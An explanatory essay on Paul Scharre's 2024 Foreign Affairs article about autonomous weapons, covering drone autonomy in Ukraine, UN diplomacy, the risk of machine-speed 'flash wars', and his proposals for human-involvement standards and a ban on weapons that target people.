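# Paul Scharre's "The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare"

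## The essay and the situation it describes

*The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* is an essay about autonomous weapons by the American defence analyst Paul Scharre, published in *Foreign Affairs* on 29 February 2024. Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon searches for, selects and attacks targets without further human decisions. Scharre expects armies to field such weapons, doubts that any treaty will ban them all, and asks governments to agree on narrower limits while there is still time.

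Scharre told TIME that his interest in the essay's subject dates from 2007, when his Army Ranger unit in Iraq came across a roadside bomb. He expected a technician in a bomb suit to defuse it, but a small robot rolled up instead. Later, at the Pentagon, he led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's first policy on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012. He left in 2013 for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and has since written *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, and *Four Battlegrounds*, on the contest between the United States and China over AI.

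Scharre starts with the jamming of drones in Ukraine, which gives both armies a reason to build drones that need no pilot. He argues that competition in speed adds to the pressure: if one side automates, its rivals will feel forced to follow, and war will likely become too fast for people to control. He grants that autonomous weapons might spare civilians by striking soldiers more precisely, but a government that cared little for civilians, or wanted to punish them, could use the same weapons to kill thousands at a time. Since he thinks a total ban is unachievable, he proposes five limited measures: a minimum standard of human involvement in decisions to kill, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, shared practices for testing, human control over nuclear weapons, and rules for encounters between drones.

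Ukraine is the only current war in the essay. Scharre does not discuss Gaza there, though it comes up in the wider debate about military AI and in his later writing. In one later article, reposted by the speakers' bureau WWSG, he lists Gaza among the places where armies have used AI in real operations.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Most of the drones in Ukraine are not autonomous weapons. To attack a tank with a remotely piloted drone, a soldier some distance away wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera, finds the tank and steers the drone into it over a radio link. With terminal guidance, the soldier still finds the tank and locks the software on to it, but the drone then flies itself into the target. An autonomous weapon would set off before anyone had seen a tank. Its software would search the area, classify what the camera picked up and attack without anyone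 approving the strike. The first two arrangements keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve each attack before it happens.

In a 2024 New York Times report, reprinted by the NZ Herald, Paul Mozur and Adam Satariano described a demonstration of terminal guidance outside Kyiv. The head of the drone company Vyriy rode off down a dirt path on a motorcycle. A colleague picked him as the target and locked a drone on to him, and the drone then chased him with no one steering it.

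Since the 1980s, armies have also had machines that fire by themselves, but only to shoot down incoming rockets, shells, missiles or aircraft. By Scharre's count, at least 30 countries operate air and missile defences, or anti-rocket systems for ground vehicles, with an automatic mode. Once a crew switches that mode on, the system detects and fires at incoming threats by itself. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and by that definition a warship's missile defence in automatic mode looks very much like one. Scharre calls such systems "partially autonomous". They fire at things already flying toward them, and the crew watches and can step in if something goes wrong. He worries instead about weapons that would travel out to look for targets.

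The line between these categories is blurry in practice because militaries are automating attacks one step at a time. In a later interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Scharre compared this to the development of self-driving cars, in which cruise control, lane keeping and automatic parking arrive as separate features.

### Why jamming pushes toward autonomy

A remotely piloted drone depends on a radio link that sends images to the pilot and commands to the drone. An enemy with a strong enough transmitter can jam the link and make the drone useless. An enemy with direction-finding equipment can trace the signal back to the pilot and attack the pilot. Scharre calls the focus on operators strategically sound, since most drones are remotely piloted and become useless without their pilots. If the drone can steer itself, both methods stop working, and the enemy has to find and destroy each drone.

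Soldiers in Ukraine describe the benefit in the same terms. One drone specialist in the 92nd Assault Brigade told the Times that self-guiding drones were already in high demand and were especially helpful against jamming. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. A unit could then often do with one or two drones what had taken eight or nine. The exact figures deserve some caution because the paper draws on interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in the technology, but an effect of that size would give any army a strong reason to consider it.

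But this evidence concerns terminal guidance and related aids to flying, while Scharre's essay is about full autonomy. Terminal guidance already overcomes most of the effect of jamming, provided the pilot can lock on before the link fails. According to CSIS, the distance at which Ukrainian software can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. Each improvement lets the pilot hand over control earlier, which makes it less urgent to take the choice of target away from the pilot. Full autonomy adds something only where jamming cuts the link before the pilot has found a target to lock on to, or where an army runs short of pilots. The pressure from a shortage of people is real in Ukraine. A co-founder of the drone company Saker told the Times that once there were not enough people, the only solution would be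 to replace them with robots.

AI is also not the only way around a jammer. Both armies fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and so have no radio link to attack. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a June 2025 assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, still described escape from jamming as something AI drones *could* bring if the two armies integrated them successfully. Jamming explains well why drones fly themselves the last kilometre, but less well why they would choose whom to kill. For that step, Scharre relies more on the competition in speed.

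### The Saker Scout

Scharre opens with a 2023 claim by the drone company Saker that it had fielded a fully autonomous weapon, the Saker Scout. Company officials said the drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. Scharre immediately adds that nobody had independently verified this. Two sentences later, though, he treats "the deployment of Saker's drone" as a sign that the time for regulation is running out, and further on he describes the drones in use in Ukraine as "currently remotely controlled".

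Ukraine certainly adopted the drone. Its defence ministry announced the approval on 4 September 2023. Shephard Media's *Ukraine approves artifiicial intelligence-enabled Saker drone for use in combat* reports from the announcement that the system consisted of a reconnaissance drone and small attack drones that adjusted to the coordinates it sent. The ministry told RBC-Ukraine, in *Ministry of Defense demonstrated Ukrainian drone with artificial intelligence* (2023), that the system recognised enemy vehicles by itself and recorded where they were. Software that finds a vehicle and passes on its position is part of an autonomous weapon only if the attack drones then strike without anyone's approval, and the claim that they do so rests on Saker's word.

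Later reporting did not settle whether Ukraine had used autonomous attack drones. When Mozur and Satariano reported on Saker in 2024, the company was producing 1,000 small circuit boards a month that soldiers could attach to ordinary drones. The boards guided a drone on its final approach to a target the pilot had chosen, and the Times confirmed videos of such strikes. Saker's chief executive also said that in recent weeks one of its reconnaissance drones had identified targets with AI and dispatched autonomous attack drones, in one case against a target 40 kilometres away. The reporters had only the company's account of this. CSIS, in a paper covering events up to December 2024, concluded that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine.

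Some of the disagreement is about what "autonomous" means. The paper notes that Ukraine has no official definition of an autonomous weapon, and that people there often call a drone "autonomous" when it is merely unmanned or can navigate by itself. The paper also sets a high standard, requiring a system that can reach its goals with little supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings, and judges the technology not good enough to meet it. Scharre says the necessary technology "certainly exists". Both can be right, because a small company could build a drone that flies to a map square and dives at the first thing its software labels a tank, but building one that does this reliably among decoys, camouflage and civilian vehicles is much harder.

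In June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) made a more dramatic claim, based on the word of a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry who described a test two years earlier with drones set to destroy anything in a given area. Gerald Mako, in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), names the source as the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy. In this account, ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their own communications link, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. Kyiv has not confirmed it, and Mako thinks it is unlikely to. If true, the test would support Scharre's warning and would have taken place within months of the essay, but it would not confirm what Saker said about 2023. Mako adds that such stories are hard to check because a drone without a data link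 may leave no video feed or operator's log.

### Three diplomatic routes in February 2024

By then, governments had been discussing these weapons for ten years, mostly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that regulates arms such as land mines and blinding lasers. The CCW has 126 member countries by Scharre's count and decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Scharre calls this "a recipe for dysfunction", and he singles out Russia and the United States for opposing a treaty banning autonomous weapons.

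In the United Nations record of the *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), the Russian delegate rejects any legally binding instrument or moratorium and argues that autonomous weapons can make fewer errors than human operators. The American delegate postpones the question, saying that the time is not right to begin negotiating a binding instrument, and recommends draft articles, written with six allies, on how existing humanitarian law applies. Under a consensus rule, either position is enough to prevent a binding instrument, at least for now.

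Supporters of a treaty therefore went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Austria put forward a resolution with 42 co-sponsors, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), and on 1 November 2023 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved it by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against, according to the UN summary, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). China, Israel, Iran and Türkiye were among those that abstained. The United States voted in favour but said it would not support a parallel process outside the CCW.

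The resolution passed by a large majority, but it only asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments and others and write a report. Stop Killer Robots, in *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, welcomed it as a step toward a legal framework. Scharre objects to where the campaigners hoped it would lead. He argues that a ban without the major military powers is meaningless, and that a vote in the Assembly cannot bring them in. The roll call partly supports him, since of the six countries he names as developing stealth combat drones, Russia and India voted no and China abstained. Still, it seems harsh to include a four-month-old process among "stalled approaches". He also describes the demand more narrowly than many governments did. He writes that around 30 countries wanted a pre-emptive ban, whereas Human Rights Watch counted more than 100 in favour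 of a new treaty combining prohibitions with restrictions.

The third route was a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which the United States issued in February 2023, at first with no other country's public endorsement. A revised version had 32 endorsing states by 1 November 2023, the day of the vote in New York, and 54 by the first meeting of its members in March 2024, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The declaration is not legally binding, but states that join accept ten measures, including legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, training for operators, rigorous testing, and safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves.

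Scharre likes the principles, especially testing, but complains that the declaration lacks meaningful restrictions on the most dangerous uses, namely antipersonnel autonomous weapons and autonomy in nuclear operations. The full text, which Steene and Jenks (2023) reproduce in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, supports him, since none of the ten measures forbids any type of weapon or mentions nuclear arms. Steene, a Pentagon official who helped develop the declaration, and Jenks, a legal adviser to the US Army, partly defend it by explaining that "military AI capabilities" covers everything from weapons to payroll and recruitment software. A document that broad was never likely to single out one class of drone, but its breadth does not explain the omission of nuclear weapons. A month after Scharre's essay, his own think tank pointed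 out in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) that the original version had included norms on nuclear weapons and that the revision that brought in the other signatories left them out.

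## How competition could take war out of human control

Scharre uses speed to explain how a war could escape human control. Jamming gives an army a reason to let its drones fly themselves, but it does not explain how that could happen. The argument about speed fills only a couple of paragraphs in the 2024 essay, but it gives the essay much of its urgency.

### From faster targeting to machine-run campaigns

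In a military attack, someone finds and identifies a target, a commander decides what to do, and a weapon strikes. AI can shorten this decision cycle at several points, for example by picking a vehicle out of hours of drone footage that an analyst would otherwise have to watch. If AI cuts the cycle from an hour to twenty minutes, the commander could use the other forty to check that the vehicle is not a school bus. Scharre accepts that this is possible in theory, but he thinks that in practice rivals will automate too, and each side will need the time it saved just to keep up.

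Scharre does not spell out why, but an artillery duel shows the reason. Suppose a gun crew needs fifteen minutes to fire and drive away. If the enemy takes thirty minutes to find the gun and shoot back, the crew is fairly safe, and its officers have time to discuss the next target. If software cuts the enemy's time to ten minutes, the crew has to leave sooner. Its officers then have less time to think, and one who asks for a second look may lose the gun.

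Swarms would add to the pressure. In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre defines a swarm as machines that move independently but adjust to one another in pursuit of a common goal. A swarm could attack from many sides, scatter under fire and regroup, and human defenders would struggle even to follow so many moving targets. People cannot fight this way in large numbers because a commander can direct only a few subordinates at a time. Armies therefore put three to five platoons in a company and three to five companies in a battalion. Software could coordinate thousands of drones without those layers.

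The commander of a swarm would set its goals, supervise it and perhaps intervene occasionally, while the machines worked out the rest. Scharre expects people to hand over authority gradually, until machines choose targets and plan and carry out whole campaigns. People would then switch the machines on and watch, "with little ability to control or even end wars". To end a war, a government has to know what its forces are doing, get them to stop, and persuade the enemy to stop at about the same time. That would be very hard if each clash were over before anyone in the capital heard of it.

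Some steps in this argument are much stronger than others. Software already speeds up targeting, which gives rivals an obvious reason to respond. The argument is weaker when it moves from choosing targets to running campaigns. A swarm may have to react within a second, but leaders have days or weeks to decide whether to besiege a city or accept a ceasefire, and fast drones do not change that. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre calls going from small swarms to AI-driven swarming across an entire battlefield "a major leap", but he does not address that leap in the 2024 essay.

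### The battlefield singularity and the stock market

Scharre calls the end point a "singularity", a term he takes from Chen Hanghui of the Chinese military's Army Command College. Chen predicted that combat would keep getting faster until the human brain could no longer cope and people would have to give up "most of the decision-making power" to machines. The retired American general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain call a similar idea "hyperwar".

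Some Chinese writing on the singularity gives people a larger role than Scharre does. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a study of Chinese military thinking about AI, describes a version in which machines do most of the fighting and people remain as planners and administrators. Commanders no longer approve each attack but keep ultimate authority. Kania traces much of the Chinese military's interest in AI to 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The military held high-level seminars on the match, and influential strategists took it as a demonstration that AI could help run a war. Go has fixed rules and a board that both players can see in full, so the match seems weak evidence of what AI could do in combat.

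In his 2024 essay, Scharre cites high-frequency trading, in which algorithms buy and sell shares within milliseconds, as a real case of machines acting far too quickly for a person to step in. In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in October 2025, he extends the comparison to flash crashes, in which automated trading helps to drive prices down before people can react. He fears a similar "flash war". One drone might fire at what its software classifies as an attack, the other side's drones would fire back, and the fight could spread before either government knew about the first shot.

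Stock exchanges respond to flash crashes with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too violently. These work because exchanges and regulators can make every trader stop. Scharre sees no way to "call timeout" in a war, where nobody has that power over both armies. Each army would have to halt its own weapons and trust the other to do the same, and the winning side would have little reason to agree.

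But a trade is only a message, so faster software speeds up nearly the whole transaction. A drone still has to fly to its target, and someone has to build, transport and charge the next one. The comparison therefore fits best where the physical part of an attack is already very short, as when a warship defends itself against incoming missiles. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre ties the pressure to automate to similar situations, where "even a split-second advantage" in shooting first helps a force survive.

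### When automating is the best reply

The spiral depends on the claim that an army has to automate if its rival does. A small payoff table helps show when that is true. The numbers are invented for illustration, and Scharre does not use such a table.

Two armies, A and B, each choose between keeping human review of attacks and automating them. If both keep human review, each scores 0. An army that automates alone gains 3 from being faster, and the slower army loses 3. Any army that automates also loses 1 from errors, such as attacks on its own troops. If both automate, neither is faster than the other, so each scores −1. The first number in each cell is A's score and the second is B's.

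| Errors cost 1 | B keeps human review | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human review** | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| **A automates** | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

If B keeps human review, A gets 2 by automating and 0 by keeping review too. If B automates, A gets −1 by automating and −3 by keeping review. A does better by automating in both cases, and so does B, although both would be better off if neither automated. Scharre fears this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

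The result changes if errors cost 4.

| Errors cost 4 | B keeps human review | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human review** | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| **A automates** | −1, −3 | −4, −4 |

A now does better by keeping human review, whatever B does. Facing a faster enemy still harms A, but less than copying that enemy would. In the interview, Scharre repeats a question from Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, about how the United States should respond if its competitors adopted machines that made faster but bad decisions. If the decisions are bad enough, the United States should not copy its competitors.

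There is also a case in between, where being the only fast army brings a gain of 1, being the only slow one brings a loss of 3, and errors bring a loss of 2. Neither army would automate first, because automating alone scores −1 and mutual restraint scores 0. But each would automate if the other did, because automating too scores −2 and staying slow scores −3. This seems closest to what Scharre reports about the US military, where officers want to keep people in control but may feel they have to respond to a rival. An agreement could help, since each army prefers restraint as long as the other shows it, but compliance would be hard to check. A drone that waits for approval looks the same from the outside as one that does not, and as Gerald Mako points out in Small Wars Journal, a software update can greatly expand what a weapon does within a week.

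The risk of a flash war would change the numbers again, because two automated forces could trigger each other's attacks. If the first table gave both armies −6 when both automate, an army facing an automated rival would do best not to automate. Each army would then have a reason to automate first and hope that the other held back.

For real armies, the numbers vary by task. A ship's crew that waits for approval to shoot down a missile may lose the ship, so navies accepted automatic defences decades ago, even though such systems can go wrong. Patriot air defence batteries were involved in friendly-fire incidents in 2003. In a confrontation like the Cuban Missile Crisis, a single error could do more harm than any gain in speed would justify, and Scharre thinks that more autonomy would have made that crisis more brittle. An officer can understand an order to defend the ship without starting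 a war, but Scharre is not confident that software would. The calculation also leaves out any harm that a government does not care about, and a ruthless government may give little weight to errors that mostly kill civilians.

### What machines decided in Ukraine, Iran and Gaza

An unconfirmed Ukrainian test in 2024 near Chasiv Yar and Bakhmut would be the clearest case of autonomy. People chose the area and put the ten drones in "Terminator mode". According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), the drones then sent back no video and attacked whatever their software identified as a target, with nobody watching. Piloted drones sent to look afterwards found what appeared to be the remains of "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

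Nothing in the account suggests that speed was the reason for the test. Tom's Hardware also describes it as a one-off. Ukraine forbids fully autonomous targeting of people in the last stage of an attack, although officials were discussing looser rules with defence companies. Ukraine is short of soldiers, so if autonomy had given it a large advantage in 2024, it would probably have used autonomy again, but no one has disclosed any further use.

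The strike in Zaporizhzhia is harder to classify. On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone flew toward a petrol station in the city, hit a wall and exploded. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, who was 19, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy, whom CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) also names. People had made the most important decisions, although the headline *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) suggests that a machine made them all. They had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at the station, according to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026). The drone then steered itself using a commercially available Nvidia chip, with no link to an operator.

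Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators believe wreckage from this and other attacks proves that Russia lets AI choose the final target. If they are right, people chose the place and the software chose exactly what to hit there, which falls somewhere between terminal guidance and an autonomous weapon. The three victims died because the drone failed to clear a building, not because the software selected them. The strike is therefore evidence of some autonomy and poor reliability, but not of a competition over speed. The reports all go back to one New York Times article. Its sources were Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

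Jamming gives both armies a reason to build such drones whatever the enemy does, so Russia's strike may not have been a response to Ukraine's test two years earlier.

The American campaign against Iran comes closer to the first link of the scenario. Scharre (2026), in *Losing the War of the Future*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in June, counts more than 13,000 US strikes in the 39-day conflict, or over 330 a day. The military used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, inside Maven, a system that combines intelligence from many sources. AI helped to rank targets and to plan which aircraft and weapons to send, while commanders often redirected planes already in the air. Maven is a decision-support system, software that recommends targets or plans to people who formally decide. According to Small Wars Journal, current American practice gives a person the final say over each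 attack.

So the Iran campaign is evidence of speed without autonomy. Even the evidence of speed is limited, because Scharre does not say how many of the 13,000 strikes depended on AI or how long they would have taken to plan without it. Iran fought back with over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, but Scharre does not report that it automated its own decisions to keep pace.

Scharre gives Gaza one sentence in the same essay, writing that the Israeli military reportedly used machine learning to process data and recommend targets. People formally approved the attacks, so this was not autonomy either. The software may have made targeting faster, but he does not say by how much. How much that approval is worth is a separate question about human judgment. The spiral requires an army to give up human decisions because its enemy has become too fast, and none of the four cases shows this happening.

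### Doubts about speed

Sceptics can accept that AI makes targeting faster and still doubt that this wins wars, because faster targeting is of limited use if bombing does not achieve the attacker's aims. In Iran, for example, the United States carried out thousands of strikes and used AI to help plan them, yet Scharre writes that it had not achieved its objectives. The Iranian government was still in power and still had a stranglehold on the Strait of Hormuz.

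There is also doubt about whether commanders will give up control. One academic quoted in New Scientist's report on the Bakhmut test concluded, according to Tom's Hardware's summary, that the attack must have shown that armies fight more effectively with people in the loop. That is a lot to conclude from one poorly documented test, but it is consistent with the absence of any known repeat.

Kania finds reasons for doubt within the Chinese military, which produced the idea of a singularity. Its commanders tend to keep decisions at the top and sometimes bypass subordinates to direct units themselves. Commanders who do not trust their officers to act alone may not trust algorithms to do so. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who then directed the Chinese military's science and technology commission, expected the highest form of intelligence to combine people and machines. Kania judged a rapid move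 to full autonomy unlikely, but also saw that distrust of officers could have the opposite effect, since commanders might prefer software.

American officers are cautious too. Scharre says in the 80,000 Hours interview that they strongly believe in keeping humans in the loop, although official policy does not require it. He compares them to cavalrymen who were unenthusiastic about tanks, and expects battlefield results to settle the matter. The comparison holds only if autonomy turns out like the tank, which nobody will know until armies have used it at scale. Scharre himself says in the interview that human judgment may stay valuable even if AI becomes better at thinking.

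### Scharre's later position

Scharre considers the loss of human control distant and uncertain, though a reader of his 2024 essay could easily think it was close. He wrote there that the window for regulation was "closing fast" and gave no date for the singularity. In the interview he says that reaching it might take several decades. *Hyperwar*, which comes from a book he published before the essay, already described swarming across whole battlefields as "likely decades away, if at all". The first autonomous weapons may well need rules soon, but some of the essay's urgency comes from the more distant prospect.

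Scharre also has no direct remedy for the race. He finds the idea of a speed limit on war appealing, but says, "I don't know how you do that in practice." None of his five proposals sets one, though a minimum standard of human involvement would slow armies down indirectly if both sides kept to it.

Parts of *Losing the War of the Future* seem at odds with Scharre's 2024 article. He urges the Pentagon to adopt AI with wartime urgency and welcomes a monthly board that waives rules standing in the way. He thinks adopting a military AI tool first matters more than inventing it. He predicts drones that search wide areas and attack "all on their own", and swarms that act faster than human pilots could, and he discusses how the United States can take full advantage of them. A Chinese planner who read this would probably conclude that China had to hurry, the reaction that drives the 2024 scenario.

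Still, the two essays do not directly contradict each other. In 2024 Scharre did not ask the United States to hold back alone, and he thought autonomous weapons too valuable for a total ban to succeed. Much of what he wants in 2026, such as cheap interceptors and better software for analysts, would not remove people from decisions to kill. When he calls for speed, he mostly means buying technology and learning to use it faster, and he warns that "speed alone won't be enough". He cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that opponents in land wars between 1956 and 1992 were on average less than three years apart in technology, and concludes that methods matter more than equipment. He also wants guardrails and training, because AI systems produce false information and can fail badly.

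Scharre's remedy has changed. In 2024 he wanted agreements with rivals to limit the damage from competition, and in 2026 he mostly wants the United States to compete better. His treatment of the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic shows the change. Anthropic wanted to restrict the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use". Scharre blames the Pentagon for mishandling the dispute and turning engineers against military work, but he does not defend the restriction itself. A government could adopt AI quickly and press its rivals for limits at the same time, but in the 2026 essay Scharre argues only for adopting it quickly.

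## Human judgment and a ban on weapons that target people

Two of Scharre's five proposals would limit how armies may use autonomous weapons on the battlefield. One would set a minimum for what a person must know before authorising an attack, and the other would ban autonomous weapons that target people. He offers both in place of a total ban.

### The case against a total ban

Scharre accepts that governments have had some success in banning weapons, from chemical weapons to cluster munitions. He argues that autonomous weapons are harder to ban because nobody has fully developed them. Governments do not know how harmful or useful these weapons would be, so they hesitate to give up a potentially valuable weapon on the basis of uncertain warnings.

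The United States, Russia and China never joined the 2008 treaty that bans cluster munitions, and both Russia and Ukraine have fired them in the current war. If that treaty still counts as a relative success, then a ban can be worth having without the major military powers.

Many treaty supporters want a mix of prohibitions and restrictions, not a total ban. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, including 66 CCW members, that were ready to negotiate from such a draft. Supporters also see the uncertainty as a reason to hurry. Pope Leo XIV and many humanitarian groups want governments to act before the weapons become too common to regulate easily, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

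Midway through the essay, Scharre calls the weapons' military value "unknown", but at the end he says that attempts to ban them are probably futile because their value is "simply too great". He could mean that governments expect the value to be great and that this expectation is enough to stop a ban. That seems a fair reading, but expectations can change, and governments might willingly give the weapons up if trials went badly.

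A third remark is harder to defend. In arguing for a ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons, Scharre says that the harm they could do "far exceeds their military value", but nobody can know this if the military value of autonomous weapons is unknown.

### A minimum standard of human involvement

Under Scharre's first proposal, a person could authorise an attack only with enough specific information to judge whether it was lawful. He names four things the person must know about but does not elaborate on them. In practice they would probably mean something like this:

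- **The target:** what the weapon is supposed to hit, and why that is a lawful target.
- **The weapon:** what its software can recognise, and how often it makes mistakes.
- **The environment:** who and what else is in the area.
- **The context:** what is happening in the battle, including anything that could soon make the attack unlawful.

Scharre adds that countries could agree to limit the area, time and targets for any use of an autonomous weapon. Such limits would help define "meaningful human control", a phrase diplomats have argued over for years. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the word "meaningful" is responsible for much of the deadlock.

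Suppose an officer wants to send autonomous drones after three rocket launchers. The table compares two invented versions of the attack.

| | Attack that passes | Attack that fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Target** | Three launchers that a reconnaissance drone filmed half an hour ago | Launchers and other military vehicles that may be in a town |
| **Weapon** | Software that the army has tested against this type of launcher | The same software, which nobody has tested among vans and pickups |
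| **Environment** | Farmland that the residents have left | Streets where people still live |
| **Context** | The launchers are firing, and no friendly troops are near | The officer does not know whether civilians are evacuating |
| **Area** | Four square kilometres | The whole town |
| **Time** | Twenty minutes | Twenty-four hours |
| **Permitted targets** | At most three launchers of one type | Anything the software labels a military vehicle |

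Even if its accuracy stays the same, the software can be expected to make more mistakes where there are more civilian vehicles. If it mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a military one, the expected number of mistakes is 0.02 on farmland with 20 abandoned tractors and 5 in a town with 5,000 civilian vehicles. If the three launchers are also in the town and the drones find them all, five of the eight vehicles they pick out would be civilian.

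Time matters for a similar reason. If the drones could hunt over the farmland for twelve hours, families might drive home in the meantime, and what the officer knew at launch would no longer be true.

Even in the attack that passes, the officer authorises the attack once, and the drones then find and hit the launchers without anyone approving each strike. The standard is therefore weaker than keeping a human in the loop, and Scharre acknowledges that it would legitimise autonomous weapons that meet it. Anyone who thinks a machine should never select a target will see that as a serious drawback. But no treaty specifically forbids these weapons now, so the standard would still take away some of armies' current freedom.

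### Objections about supervision and definitions

In *AI Weapons and the Dangerous Illusion of Human Control* (*Foreign Affairs*, December 2024), Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter argue that people cannot supervise AI weapons. The software is often too sophisticated for even well-trained operators, and armies plan to use it on a scale too large for meaningful intervention. In combat, operators would also be under great stress and might lose contact with their weapons. Elbaum and Panter conclude that armies should learn to trust their models in peacetime and then let them work with little interference.

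This objection is strong against any plan in which an operator watches hundreds of drones and stops the bad attacks, but weaker against Scharre's standard, which requires a judgment before launch, when an officer may have more time and a working radio. The officer still needs to know how the weapon will behave, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that many AI weapons are black boxes that respond to countless features of their surroundings. An officer can use a shell without understanding its chemistry because it behaves much the same in every field, whereas software that works in one field may fail in the next because the enemy has hung nets over the vehicles.

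Elbaum and Panter's remedy has the same weakness, because the trust an army builds in a weapon during peacetime is justified only if peacetime tests predict how the weapon will behave in war. If the tests do predict that, an officer can use the results to meet Scharre's standard.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) raises similar concerns but reaches the opposite conclusion. Autonomy is most useful when communications fail and decisions have to be fast, but that is also when current AI is most dangerous and operators are most inclined to trust it too much. The paper therefore recommends that Congress set a legal minimum for human involvement.

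A legal minimum could easily become a formality. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. The warning also applies to decision-support systems, including those in Gaza, where people formally approved the attacks. Scharre partly answers it because his standard depends on what the person knows, so an officer who approved a list of targets without looking at them would not meet it. But outsiders could rarely find out what the officer knew.

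Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both used to work on emerging technology at the Pentagon, object to the terms of the debate. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published in October 2026 by the Council on Foreign Relations, they write that autonomy is a matter of degree. People who say "autonomous weapon" may mean a cruise missile that can fly without GPS or a machine that decides for itself whom to kill. Horowitz and Kahn would ask how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and attacking targets.

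That does little to weaken the minimum standard, because limits on area, time and targets restrict discretion and make sense for a weapon with a little autonomy or a lot. A ban is more vulnerable because it has to define what is forbidden. The Pentagon's own definition is unclear. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a weapon can count as semi-autonomous if it attacks a "discrete group of potential targets", which might include a particular formation of tanks. A drone could then choose among the tanks by itself and still fall outside a ban on autonomous weapons. The definition may also change, since CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomy within 90 days and to review it every year.

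Elbaum and Panter attack a general consensus about human control, and Horowitz and Kahn criticise loose language in Washington and at AI companies, but neither pair targets Scharre.

One of those companies is Anthropic, which in 2026 refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Kahn think the rupture resulted partly from the difference between that phrase and the Pentagon's own term, "autonomous weapon systems". In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz says he has no problem with Anthropic's position but that nobody knows what "fully autonomous weapons" means. The immediate military stakes may have been small, since he and Kahn see no clear benefit yet from putting large language models into such weapons. They expect a weapon to need narrow software that runs on board. A supplier's refusal covers only its own products, and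 the Pentagon can look for another.

### Weapons that target people

Scharre bases his second proposal on the difficulty of telling from someone's appearance whether an attack on them is lawful. A tank is a military object whoever is driving it, but a person with a rifle may be a combatant or a farmer protecting his land, and many combatants wear no uniform. People often struggle to tell the difference, and Scharre expects algorithms to do much worse. He also doubts that a machine could reliably tell a soldier who is surrendering from one who is pretending to.

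The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants such a ban. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks. It adds wounded and sick soldiers to Scharre's list of people a machine might wrongly kill. It also fears that police forces would use the weapons and that armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

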